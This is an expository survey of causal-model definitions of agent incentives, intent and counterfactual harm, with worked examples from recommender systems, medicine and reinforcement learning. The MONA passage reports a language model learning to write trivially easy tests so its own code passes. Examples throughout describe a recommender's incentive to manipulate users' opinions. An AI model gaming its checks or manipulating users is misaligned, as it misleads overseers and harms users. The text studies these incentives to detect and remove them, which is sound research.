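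Even with the beliefs settled, what a person counts as intending depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model instead has only a variable for his death, which stops the trolley, they intend to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and think the second model suits someone who can't imagine the man surviving the collision.

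The content recommender has the same problem. Political posts get an average of 1.8 clicks, and apolitical posts get none. If the recommender showed apolitical posts but users' opinions shifted as they would have after political ones, it would get only 0.8. Guaranteeing the opinions is therefore not enough to match political posts, but guaranteeing the clicks is, so the recommender does not intend to shift opinions. Suppose we split the clicks into those that come directly from the posts and those that come from shifted opinions. With apolitical posts, guaranteeing the direct clicks gives 1, guaranteeing the opinions gives 0.8, and guaranteeing both gives 1.8. Opinions now belong to a smallest sufficient set, so the recommender intends to shift them, although its behaviour and its effect on users have not changed.

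### Adding an effect or taking it away

Carey calls the kind of intent described so far *additive*, because we give the inferior policy an effect that it lacks. One can also take the effect away from the better policy. Let π* be the policy the agent chose and π′ an inferior one. There is *subtractive* intent to influence the variables in a set Z if

E_{π*}[U_{Z_{π′}}] ≤ E_{π′}[U],

and no smaller part of Z is enough. Without its effect on Z, the chosen policy would be no better than the alternative.

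Additive and subtractive intent differ when effects depend on each other. In the earlier example, a patient takes aspirin only if a doctor prescribes a treatment, and recovers only with both. Aspirin without the treatment would achieve nothing, so the doctor has no additive intent to influence whether the patient takes it. But the treatment without aspirin would also achieve nothing, so the doctor does have subtractive intent. If either the treatment or the aspirin alone were enough for recovery, the doctor would have additive intent but not subtractive intent.

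Subtractive intent is closer to an instrumental control incentive, since both start from the optimal policy and remove one of its effects. The incentive requires only that utility change, whereas subtractive intent requires the policy to lose its entire advantage. In the original model, removing the recommender's effect on opinions reduces its clicks from 1.8 to 1. This is enough for the incentive but not for subtractive intent, because the policy still gets more clicks than showing apolitical posts, which get none.

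### Testing machines for intent

An AI system's causal model is hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also define intent through behaviour. If the system changes its policy when an outcome is guaranteed, that outcome was one of its reasons for choosing the original policy. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs if the agent chooses optimally after every possible intervention and keeps its original policy only when that policy earns strictly more than the alternative.

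They first apply the test to experiments by other researchers with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and carried on to the right, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end of the level once the coin was in front of it, so by the behavioural definition it had intended to get the coin.

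Ward and colleagues then try the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They give it a prompt, add words that guarantee some outcome, and check whether the meaning of its reply changes:

| Original prompt and reply | Added to the prompt | New reply | Apparent intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a suspected heart attack asks about chewing aspirin; GPT-4 advises calling for help and not self-treating | An ambulance is on its way | Advises chewing aspirin, barring an allergy | To get the user to seek help |
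| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" and hints at a yellow fruit | The user suggests a banana | Stops hinting | To make the user say "banana" |
| As above | The user suggests an apple | Keeps hinting | Not to make the user say "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive; GPT-4 translates them | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses | To teach the user how to make it? |

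In a further test, GPT-4 is told that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It hints at monkeys until the user says "monkey", then hints at bananas, which suggests that it intended the user to say "monkey" as well as "banana".

These are single exchanges, with no repeated trials or success rates, so they show how the method works but not how reliable it is. For the last row of the table, Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone how to make it. Alternatively, it may have known all along but given more weight to avoiding harm once the explosive was named. In both cases, the added words did more than guarantee an outcome. This problem is hard to avoid with a language model, because the only way to guarantee something in a conversation is to give the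 model new information.

### Side effects and the baseline

An effect can be large without being intended. Suppose clicks depend only on the posts, so that U = D, but political posts still shift the opinions of impressionable users. The recommender then has no instrumental control incentive on opinions, but its best policy changes the opinions of 40% of users.

Carey's *impact incentive* covers such effects. We choose a baseline policy π′, such as always showing apolitical posts, and a measure of distance δ between values of a variable W. There is an impact incentive on W if, for every optimal policy π, the average distance exceeds a chosen threshold c:

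Σ P(ε) × δ(W under π in case ε, W under π′ in case ε) > c.

Carey's formula takes an average but also contains the phrase "for some assignment ε", which is unnecessary for an average. If δ is 1 when two opinions differ and 0 when they agree, the average distance in the example is 0.4.

This definition compares the same user under two policies, so it has the same problem as the fair-coin family. Suppose half of all users vote for the Red party and half for the Blue party, whichever posts they see. Suppose also that political posts switch a share q of users from Red to Blue and another share q from Blue to Red. The average distance is then 2q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. But the two distributions of votes are identical for every q, so no experiment can determine whether the posts changed everyone's vote or no one's.

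The uncertainty matters in practice if designers use the distance as a penalty, known as an *impact measure*. Suppose political posts earn one click more than apolitical ones, and the designers subtract twice the average distance. Political posts are then worth 1 − 4q, so the recommender should show them only if q is below 0.25, but the designers can't find out whether it is.

Carey suggests comparing the distributions of W under the two policies instead. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(w) × log[P(w)/P′(w)] over the possible values w, where P and P′ are the two distributions. It is zero exactly when the distributions are the same, and experiments can measure both. In the voting example, the divergence is zero for every q, so a penalty based on it would do nothing to stop a recommender that reversed every vote. Someone concerned only with the election result might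 accept that, but someone who thinks each voter has a claim not to be manipulated is less likely to.

The measured rates still reveal something about individual cases. If W has two values, and one of them occurs with probability p₁ under the optimal policy and p₀ under the baseline, the share of cases that differ lies between |p₁ − p₀| and min(p₁ + p₀, 2 − p₁ − p₀). For the votes this gives the useless range of 0 to 1. For the shifted opinions it gives exactly 0.4, because apolitical posts never shift anyone's opinion. (The divergence of the optimal distribution from the baseline is infinite in that example, since the formula divides by the baseline probability of a shift, which is zero.)

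Designers who worry about intent rather than impact can use a *path-specific objective*, which is a training goal defined by a nested counterfactual. For the recommender, Carey considers a reward that leaves out clicks due to changed opinions. In the original model, this reduces the reward for political posts from 1.8 to 1 and removes the incentive to shift opinions. But apolitical posts still get no reward, so the recommender shows political posts anyway and shifts just as many opinions. Carey notes that path-specific objectives work only if the variable, such as users' opinions, is robust to unintended influence, and that an impact measure is more suitable when designers want to keep a variable near a particular value. For example, they might want a recommender to protect users from extremist content that other people create. However, an impact measure makes the agent's objective depend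 on the variable, which gives the agent an instrumental control incentive over it.

### Counterfactual harm

An impact measure penalises improvements as much as changes for the worse. To penalise only changes for the worse, we need a definition of harm. Many philosophers favour the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* lists two rivals, one on which people suffer harm if they are worse off than before, and one on which they suffer harm if they are simply badly off.

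Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, express the comparative account in a structural causal model. They compare the action a with a default action ā, such as giving a placebo. If the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced. U is the utility of the affected person, which need not be the agent's own. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

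Average benefit minus average harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to cause one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it more cautious, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where λ is the agent's *harm aversion*.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but they affect different patients:

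| Share of patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive only if treated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Survive either way | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Die either way | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Survive only if untreated | 0 | 0.1 |

If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the last row is the expected harm. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would prefer treatment 1, and any positive λ gives the same preference.

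The figure of 0.1 assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have survived without it and patients who would have died. A trial would show only survival rates of 0.8 with either treatment and 0.5 without, and these rates are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. To distinguish the treatments, doctors need to know something about how they work.

### Objectives without counterfactuals

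Richens and colleagues prove that an objective without counterfactuals, such as one that penalises deaths more after treatment 2, can't make an agent avoid harm in every environment. They call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the action, its context and the outcome that occurs. They call an action *strictly harmful* if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any factual objective, some change in how outcomes come about will make a policy that maximises the objective take strictly harmful actions, even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The theorem assumes a default and two other actions, none of which the user prefers so strongly that the outcome becomes irrelevant.

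For example, suppose an extra penalty leads the agent to choose treatment 1, and then the two treatments' mechanisms swap, so that treatment 1 is now the one that kills 20% of patients. Both treatments still have an 80% recovery rate. A factual objective gives them the same scores as before, so the agent still chooses treatment 1.

The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not that it is likely. In this example, a counterfactual objective would help only if the agent found out about the swap, which it couldn't do from recovery rates. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the structural causal model, though they also describe how to calculate upper bounds on harm when it doesn't.

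Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. An assistant that only maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. The harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return. It either makes the trade, which cannot leave her worse off, or multiplies the investment, depending on λ.

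Richens and colleagues use a dose-response model for the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, to examine how much harm aversion might matter in medicine. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms, and they measure harm against a dose of zero. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day with no harm aversion (λ = 0) and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the best dose, giving up 0.2% of the expected improvement halves the harm, and giving up 2% reduces it by 90%.

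These numbers come from calculations with a fitted model, not from treating patients at the lower doses. They also depend on keeping each patient's random terms the same at every dose. If we drew the noise term afresh for each dose, the model would predict the same trial results but more harm.

### Should doctors count harm separately?

In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) contrast counterfactual harm with what they call *interventionist harm*. A treatment is harmful in the interventionist sense if patients with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. Neither treatment in the example above is harmful in this sense, because both raise the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

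Their bluntest objection is that more people will generally die if policy-makers give extra weight to counterfactual harm. Suppose a harm-averse doctor must choose between treatment 2 and a weaker version of treatment 1 that cures only half of patients and so has a survival rate of 75%. With λ = 1, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and the weaker treatment scores 0.75, so the doctor chooses the weaker treatment and five more patients in every hundred die.

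A defender can reply that harm aversion is supposed to treat killing a patient as worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that patients almost never learn which response type they belong to, so although anyone can count deaths, no one can check afterwards whether a harm-averse policy achieved its aim.

They also explain when experiments are enough to choose between treating and not treating. Each response type has a gain in utility from treatment. If the gains for the two types whose survival depends on treatment have the same sum as the gains for the two types whose survival doesn't, only the survival rates matter. With ordinary survival as the utility, the gains are 1 and −1 for the first pair and 0 and 0 for the second, so both sums are 0. Harm aversion changes −1 to −1 − λ, so the first sum becomes −λ and no longer matches the second.

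When the totals differ, the evidence may not show which option is better, so the doctor needs another rule for choosing. One rule minimises the worst possible regret and another maximises the worst possible utility. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that such rules can lead to different decisions however much data we have.

Defenders of counterfactual harm often appeal to the law, where a doctor may be liable only if the patient would have been fine "but for" the treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if the law requires certainty about this at the time of treatment, ordinary probabilities are enough, because the requirement is met only when death is certain with the treatment and survival is certain without it. Their reply doesn't cover Tian and Pearl's painkiller lawsuit, where nobody could have been certain beforehand that the drug would kill the man. The conclusion that it did depends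 on knowing that he took it and died.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected that rational decision makers should not ignore counterfactual considerations. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) replied in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. They report a general result that the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm, and conclude that supporters of either kind would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The choice between treatment 2 and the weaker treatment shows that this agreement can't extend to someone who gives harm extra weight.

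The newest objection concerns choices among more than two treatments. In *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument* (2026), Sawant and Stensrud imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
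| 3. Multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would end up prescribing weak antibiotics. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Ranking treatments by expected utility can't produce this cycle, because each treatment gets a single number. If we use the outcome's position in the list as its utility, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5.

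The circle arises because the doctor counts how many patients do better or worse, but not by how much. Richens and colleagues avoid this by measuring harm as lost utility. With a fixed default, each treatment again has a single score. If the doctor instead makes each new treatment the default for the next comparison, a switch requires the average benefit to be at least 1 + λ times the average harm. For any one patient, switching directly from the first treatment to the third can't cause more harm than the two separate steps combined. If both steps are acceptable, the direct switch is too.

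### Harm as something an action causes

The poisoning of Smith is a problem for a simple comparison with a default. If Jones had not poisoned him, Black would have had him shot, so Smith would have been no better off and the formula for h gives zero. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) avoids this by defining harm through actual causation. The poisoning is an actual cause of Smith's death, as we saw, so it can harm him despite Black's plan.

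They also replace the default action with a default level of utility. In simple deterministic cases, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and a different action would have led to a better result. Suppose a man considers giving his neighbour a lawnmower but keeps it. She would have been better off with the gift, but he hasn't harmed her if her default utility is that of a person without a free lawnmower. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by making "keep the lawnmower" the default action. Both approaches require someone to decide what the neighbour was entitled to expect.

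Richens and colleagues offer a path-dependent version of their measure for more complicated situations. They argue that the puzzles about harm are the same ones found in the study of actual causation. They object that the definition by Beckers and colleagues sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, is too hard to compute except in simple models, and wouldn't work for the aripiprazole example, where doses and outcomes are continuous.

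In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their account to degrees of harm and to harm that affects groups. They interpret Mueller and Pearl's proposal as a generalisation of the ordinary decision rule, with a parameter that plays the same role as λ. They also point out that the medical debate has considered only harm to individuals, although how to combine harms across a group matters there too.

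Defining harm through actual causation doesn't make it easier to measure. If a patient dies after treatment 2, we still have to know whether that patient would have lived without it.

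## What the graph alone can rule out

Whether an agent has a given incentive can depend on response types that no experiment reveals. But some counterfactual claims hold for every set of functions that fits the graph. In the recommender's graph, for example, no directed path (a path that follows the arrows) leads from the posts to whether the user was impressionable beforehand, so different posts would not have changed that trait for any user.

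Suppose we fix the background values ε, change the decision to d, and recompute the variables in the order of the arrows. If no directed path leads from the decision to a variable X, none leads to X's parents either. All of X's inputs therefore stay the same, so its function returns the same value, and X_d(ε) = X(ε) for every ε. By the same reasoning, if no directed path leads from X to the utility, setting X to any value x leaves the utility unchanged: U_x(ε) = U(ε).

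An instrumental control incentive on X therefore requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, giving X the value it would have had under another decision doesn't change utility for any setting ε of the background variables, so it doesn't change average utility either. Everitt and colleagues prove this for every SCIM with a single decision. The argument doesn't use the probabilities of the background variables, so it would hold even if they depended on one another, but it does rely on the arrows missing from the graph, which are assumptions about the world.

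### Tests for four incentives

A graph *admits* an incentive on X if at least one SCIM with that graph has the incentive. In the single-decision case, Carey gives these tests:

| Incentive on X | The graph admits it exactly when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Response incentive | A directed path leads from X to the decision, after we remove the arrows from useless observations | Race, for the grade predictor |
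| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node | Opinions, for the recommender |
| Intent (additive or subtractive) | The same kind of path exists in the agent's own model | Opinions, for the recommender |
| Impact incentive | Directed paths lead from the decision to X and from the decision to a utility node | Opinions, even if they don't affect clicks |

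A test is *sound* if it never rules out an incentive that some model with the graph has. It is *complete* if it rules out every incentive that no model with that graph has. All four tests are sound and complete.

Ward and colleagues proved the test for their version of intent, and Carey extended it to subtractive intent. If X is not on a path from the decision to utility, guaranteeing its value changes nothing, so X can't belong to a smallest set of variables that explains the agent's choice. Because intent depends on the agent's beliefs, the test applies to the graph of the agent's model, which may contain arrows that the true graph lacks.

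An impact incentive needs a utility node downstream of the decision because otherwise every policy is optimal. The baseline policy would then be optimal too, and its distance from itself is zero. (Carey's formal definition limits impact incentives to variables that are not descendants of the decision. This must be a slip, since the decision can't affect such variables and the test requires the opposite.)

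### Removing useless observations

In the grade predictor's graph, directed paths lead to the predicted grade from gender, high school, and race (through high school). But an optimal predictor has no reason to use gender, so we need a way to discard the arrow from gender before looking for paths.

An observation is useless if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. For gender, we therefore treat the predicted grade and the high school as known. The path gender → predicted grade → accuracy is a chain through a known variable, so it is blocked. The other path is

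gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy.

The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so knowing it leaves the path open at that point. But the high school is the middle of a fork, so knowing it blocks the path. Gender is therefore useless, and we delete its arrow.

High school passes the test because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy contains no known variable between its ends. The arrow from high school to predicted grade therefore stays, which preserves the path race → high school → predicted grade. As a result, the graph allows a response incentive on race but not on gender. This conclusion doesn't depend on the average accuracy of the predictions or the share of each group at each school.

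Deleting the arrows is valid because some optimal policy ignores all the useless observations. To build one, Everitt and colleagues start with any optimal policy and choose one possible set of values for the useless observations. The new policy always acts as the old one would if it saw those values. It does equally well because the useless observations carry no information about utility once the decision and the remaining observations are known. If X can affect the decision only through useless observations, this policy never responds to X, and one such optimal policy is enough to rule out a response incentive.

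Everitt and colleagues prove that we can safely delete every arrow the graph test marks as useless, all at once. This would be unsafe if the test marked two observations that are each useless only because the agent has the other, like Mr Jones's two websites with identical forecasts. The test keeps both websites because it doesn't rely on the copying being exact, and each website remains connected to the weather through the original forecast.

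Unlike the argument from missing paths, this one relies on d-separation, so it requires the background variables to be independent. If something outside the graph influenced both gender and grades, knowing gender could improve the predictions.

### Why no graphical test could rule out more

To show that a test is complete, we need to find, for every graph that passes it, a model that has the incentive. For an instrumental control incentive, Everitt and colleagues let the decision be 0 or 1 and copy its value along the path through X to the utility. Every variable off the path is always 0.

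In the recommender's graph, this gives O = D and U = O. The only optimal policy is D = 1, which earns 1. If opinions took the value they would have under D = 0, the recommender would earn 0, so it has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The same model is also an example of both kinds of intent, because the policy's whole advantage comes from its effect on opinions. For an impact incentive, we copy the decision along one path to X and along another to the utility. The optimal policy then sets X to 1, while a baseline of D = 0 leaves it at 0.

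A response incentive needs a different construction, because information has to flow towards the decision. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* explains, the model must make expected utility vary with the observation. Dependence between the observation and the utility is not enough, because an observation might reveal how variable the utility will be without revealing anything about its average. Everitt and colleagues found this gap in a proof that Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted in 1999.

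Their own construction uses coins worth −1 or 1. In a simple case, the agent sees a coin W and a signal C = W × S, where S is a hidden coin, and its utility is D × S. Neither observation alone reveals anything about S, but their product is S. The only optimal policy is therefore D = W × C, which earns 1 every time. Without W, the agent would earn 0 on average.

This shows that W is material, but we also need the decision to respond to it. Flipping W also flips C, so the decision stays the same. Everitt and colleagues solve this by giving the variables a third possible value, 0. Setting W to 0 makes C 0 too, so the agent learns nothing about S. Its decision can then match S in at most half of all cases. It matched every time before, so the decision must have changed in some cases.

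### Admitting an incentive and having one

Completeness guarantees only that some model with the graph has the incentive. The real environment may be a different model. Suppose each shifted opinion adds k clicks, so that U = D + kO, where political posts shift the opinions of 40% of users as before. Removing the recommender's effect on opinions then costs it 0.4k clicks:

| Clicks added by a shifted opinion, k | Expected clicks under the optimal policy | Clicks lost without the effect on opinions |
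|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.004 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 81 | 80 |

All four models fit the same graph. The top row has no incentive and the bottom row has a very strong one, so the graph doesn't determine whether there is an incentive or how strong it is.

Even if we draw an arrow only where a function depends on a variable, which excludes k = 0, effects can still cancel out. If a shifted opinion is equally likely to add a click or remove one, independently of everything else, it always changes the number of clicks but not the average. The definition compares averages, so there is still no instrumental control incentive.

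Variables that are d-connected in a graph are dependent in almost all models with that graph. Carey suggests that a similar result might hold for incentives, but nobody had proved one when he wrote his thesis. Such a result would still not establish how strong the incentives are.

It is easy to confuse a graph admitting an incentive with an agent having it. The main theorem of *MONA* is stated as if every ordinary reinforcement learner has control incentives on later states, but the proof shows only that the graph admits them. The theorem is right that agents trained with MONA have no such incentives, because no path leads through later states to anything those agents are rewarded for.

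Evidence that an ordinary learner exploits such a path has to come from outside the graph. In one of the *MONA* experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA. The experiments also showed that such behaviour can return if the overseer's approval depends on the outcome of an action. In the graph, this dependence adds an arrow from a later state to the approval, which restores a path through that state.

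Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behaviour disappears. The *MONA* paper notes that an agent could take a step that enables later cheating, because that step also happens to earn a high immediate reward.

### One system, two diagrams

The tests also depend on what we count as the agent and its utility. Carey illustrates this with AI researcher Paul Christiano's example of a Q-learning system. In a one-step problem, such a system learns an estimate q(s, d) of the average reward for making decision d in state s, then chooses the decision with the highest estimate.

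Suppose the recommender learns in this way. After enough practice, its estimates are 1.8 clicks for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones. We can draw the system in two ways:

| | Whole learning system as the agent | Only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Actual clicks | The estimate q |
| Path from posts through opinions to utility? | Yes | No |
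| Utility with political posts | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Utility if opinions stay as they would be after apolitical posts | 1 | 1.8 |
| Instrumental control incentive on opinions? | Yes | No |

In the right-hand column, the shift in opinions is a side effect. Holding opinions fixed would reduce the actual clicks but wouldn't change an estimate the system has already learned. Yet the computer, the posts and the users are the same in both columns. The estimate for political posts is high partly because shifted opinions produced extra clicks during training, so the system's behaviour is as well adapted to shifting opinions as it is in the other column.

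Both verdicts are correct for their diagrams. The right-hand diagram takes the estimates as given, so it can't represent how they would change if opinions stopped affecting clicks and the system trained again. Someone worried about manipulation should use the left-hand diagram, or at least include the impact incentive on opinions, which both diagrams admit. Carey notes that modelling the learning of q as a second agent that tries to predict rewards accurately would not change which variables pass the test for an instrumental control incentive. *Discovering Agents* (2022) identifies decisions from links between the mechanisms behind the variables, but Carey points out that this still depends on which variables we treat as mechanisms.

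### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one of them can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock with two dials and the code 9–9. The agent sets one dial and then the other, and earns 1 if the lock opens. It has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second dial if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because then the lock will stay shut whatever it does next.

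To define the incentive, Carey fixes the policy for every decision except one, which leaves an ordinary single-decision SCIM. We can then ask whether the incentive exists for all or some of the fixed policies, and we can consider either every policy or only the optimal ones. This gives four versions. To separate them, suppose we add a master setting to the first dial that opens the lock by itself, and then a bonus of 1 for using it:

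| Incentive on the second dial | Every policy | Every optimal policy | Some optimal policy | Some policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lock | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock with a master setting | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Master setting with a bonus | No | No | No | Yes |

An incentive in any column implies one in every column to its right. The versions for optimal policies suit a fully trained agent, while the others also apply to an agent that still makes mistakes.

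The single-decision tests remain sound for all four versions. We treat every other decision as a chance node and apply the test as usual. If the resulting graph doesn't admit a response, instrumental control or impact incentive, no policy for the other decisions can create one.

Completeness is harder, because the other decisions serve the same utility and may undo a construction that copies values along a path. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give an example with two decisions. The agent sees a coin, then chooses a message as its first decision. At the second decision, it sees both the message and the coin, and gets a utility of 1 for reporting the coin correctly. It can do this without the message, so it doesn't need to see the coin at the first decision.

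Adding another task makes the early observation matter. Two hidden coins lie in positions 0 and 1, and the message determines which of them the agent sees before its second decision. The agent must then name a position and say how the coin there landed. It earns 1 if it is right about that coin, and another 1 if the position matches the original coin, which is also labelled 0 or 1. To earn 2 every time, its message has to copy the original coin. If it can't see the original coin at the first decision, its message will be wrong half the time, and it can average at most 1.75.

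*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) contains the first completeness proof for value of information with several decisions. It covers *soluble* diagrams, in which all the relevant information from earlier decisions is available at later ones, and leaves response and instrumental control incentives to future work. It does not cover an agent that sees a coin, writes itself a note and later sees only the note. For agents that forget in this way, Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 paper gives the strongest known test for useless observations. The 2024 paper proves that one of this test's conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs, but leaves open whether the whole test is complete.

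## Counterfactuals about the agent's policy

Suppose an agent sees how a fair coin lands and then calls heads or tails. Its reward is 1 if its call D matches the coin W, and 0 otherwise. Its only optimal policy is to call what it sees, which earns 1 every time. What would its reward have been if the reward rule had been reversed, so that only a wrong call was rewarded?

If the agent had already settled on its policy, it would still have called what it saw and earned 0. If it had known about the new rule when choosing its policy, it would have called the opposite and earned 1. Both answers use the same functions and background variables, so we can't tell from the SCIM which one is meant, and whoever asks the question has to specify whether the policy stays fixed.

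### Nodes for rules and policies

Hammond and colleagues represent this choice by giving every variable an extra parent, called its *mechanism node*, whose value is a whole rule. The mechanism node for W holds the probability of heads, the one for U holds the payment rule, and the one for D holds the agent's policy. Dawid's 2002 article included such nodes, but without arrows between them. Hammond and colleagues add arrows into the policy node from the mechanisms the agent takes into account. An arrow from the payment rule to the policy means the agent might choose a different policy under a different rule.

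Such arrows violate the common assumption that changing one mechanism in a causal model leaves the others unchanged. For example, making a sprinkler stronger may change when a gardener turns it on, although it doesn't change how grass responds to water.

The model also needs a *rationality relation*, which specifies the policies the agent might choose given the other mechanisms. Here, those are the optimal policies. For an agent that settles for a good enough policy, the relation could include every policy within some margin of the best.

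This relation determines which arrows we need. Which policies are optimal can depend on the probability of heads, even though the agent sees the coin. If the coin always landed tails, it wouldn't matter what the agent planned to do after heads, so more policies would be optimal. We must therefore keep the arrow from the coin's mechanism to the policy. We can delete it if we require the agent to choose optimally after every observation, even one with probability zero.

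To reverse the payments after the agent has chosen its policy, we replace the function for U and leave the mechanism nodes unchanged, so the agent keeps the policy that solved the original decision problem. To reverse them beforehand, we change the mechanism node for U. This change reaches the policy through the arrow, so we solve the decision problem with the reversed payments.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to agents that know about some changes but not others. Suppose our agent sees the coin on a screen, and someone reverses both the payments and the screen. If the agent knows only about the payments, it calls the opposite of what the screen shows. That call matches the real coin, so the agent earns 0 under the reversed payments. It would earn 1 if it knew about both changes or neither.

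### The causal hierarchy with an agent in it

Hammond and colleagues extend all three levels of the causal hierarchy to models with agents. With only one agent, the corresponding models are the influence diagram, the CID and the SCIM. At each level we can ask about a decision after the agent has chosen its policy, or about the policy itself:

| Level | Question about the decision | Earns | Question about the policy | Earns |
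|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | The agent calls tails. What does it earn? | 1 | The agent's policy is always to call tails. What does it earn? | No answer |
| Interventional | Someone makes the agent call tails. What does it earn? | 0.5 | Someone makes the agent adopt the policy of always calling tails. What does it earn? | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | The agent called heads. What would it have earned by calling tails? | 0 | The agent's policy is to call what it sees. What would it have earned by always calling tails? | 0.5 |

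When no one intervenes, the agent calls tails only if the coin lands tails, so if we see it call tails, we can infer that it earns 1. If someone makes it call tails, its call no longer depends on the coin. If the agent called heads, the coin must have landed heads, so calling tails would have earned nothing.

The top question on the right has no answer because no optimal policy always calls tails. The bottom one has a different answer from its neighbour because we can't infer how the coin landed from the agent's policy.

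In general, the answer to each kind of question is a set, with one member for each policy the agent might have. For an associational question, we use the optimal policies that could have produced the evidence. For an interventional one, we use the policies that are optimal after the change if the agent knows about it, and the original optimal policies if it doesn't. A counterfactual can involve two policies, π in the actual case and π′ in the hypothetical one. The probability that X would have been x after a change I, given evidence z, is

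Σ P^π(ε | z) × P^π′(X_I = x | ε), summed over the background values ε.

We use the actual policy π to interpret the evidence and the hypothetical policy π′ to work out what would have happened. If the change comes after the policy choice, π′ is the same as π.

Hammond and colleagues remark that, for a single agent like this one, changing a variable's rule after the policy choice is essentially equivalent to changing its mechanism node. This is true of the decision, as the middle row of the table illustrates, because there is no other agent to adapt. But it isn't true of every variable, since reversing the payments gives 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

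### When several policies are optimal

If Mr Jones loses nothing by watering, he should water on dry days and can do as he likes on wet ones. Suppose it was dry and he watered. Would he have watered if it had rained? The answer is yes if his policy is "always water" and no if it is "water only when dry". If he might also decide at random on wet days, the probability that he would have watered could be anything from 0 to 1. This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about response types, because we know exactly how the grass and the weather work but not which of several equally good policies Mr Jones has.

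Hammond and colleagues suggest asking what holds for every optimal policy or what holds for at least one. The definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives use the first approach. Other options are to report the highest and lowest answers or to assign a probability to each policy.

Evidence can rule out some candidate policies. If we see Mr Jones leave the sprinkler off on a wet day, his policy can't be "always water". Suppose he had valued green grass twice as much when he chose his policy. Exactly the same policies would have been optimal, so to say whether he would still have left the sprinkler off that day, we have to decide whether to use what we learned about his actual policy.

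Under what Hammond and colleagues call the *simplicity principle*, we solve the changed problem afresh and ignore that evidence, so the answer could again be anything from 0 to 1. Under their *closest possible world principle*, we keep the evidence if the change doesn't alter which policies he might choose, so he would have left the sprinkler off. They mostly use the first principle, which is easier to apply and closer to earlier work, but acknowledge that it can discard relevant information. The second gives the more sensible answer here, because caring more about the grass wouldn't give him a reason to start watering it in the rain.

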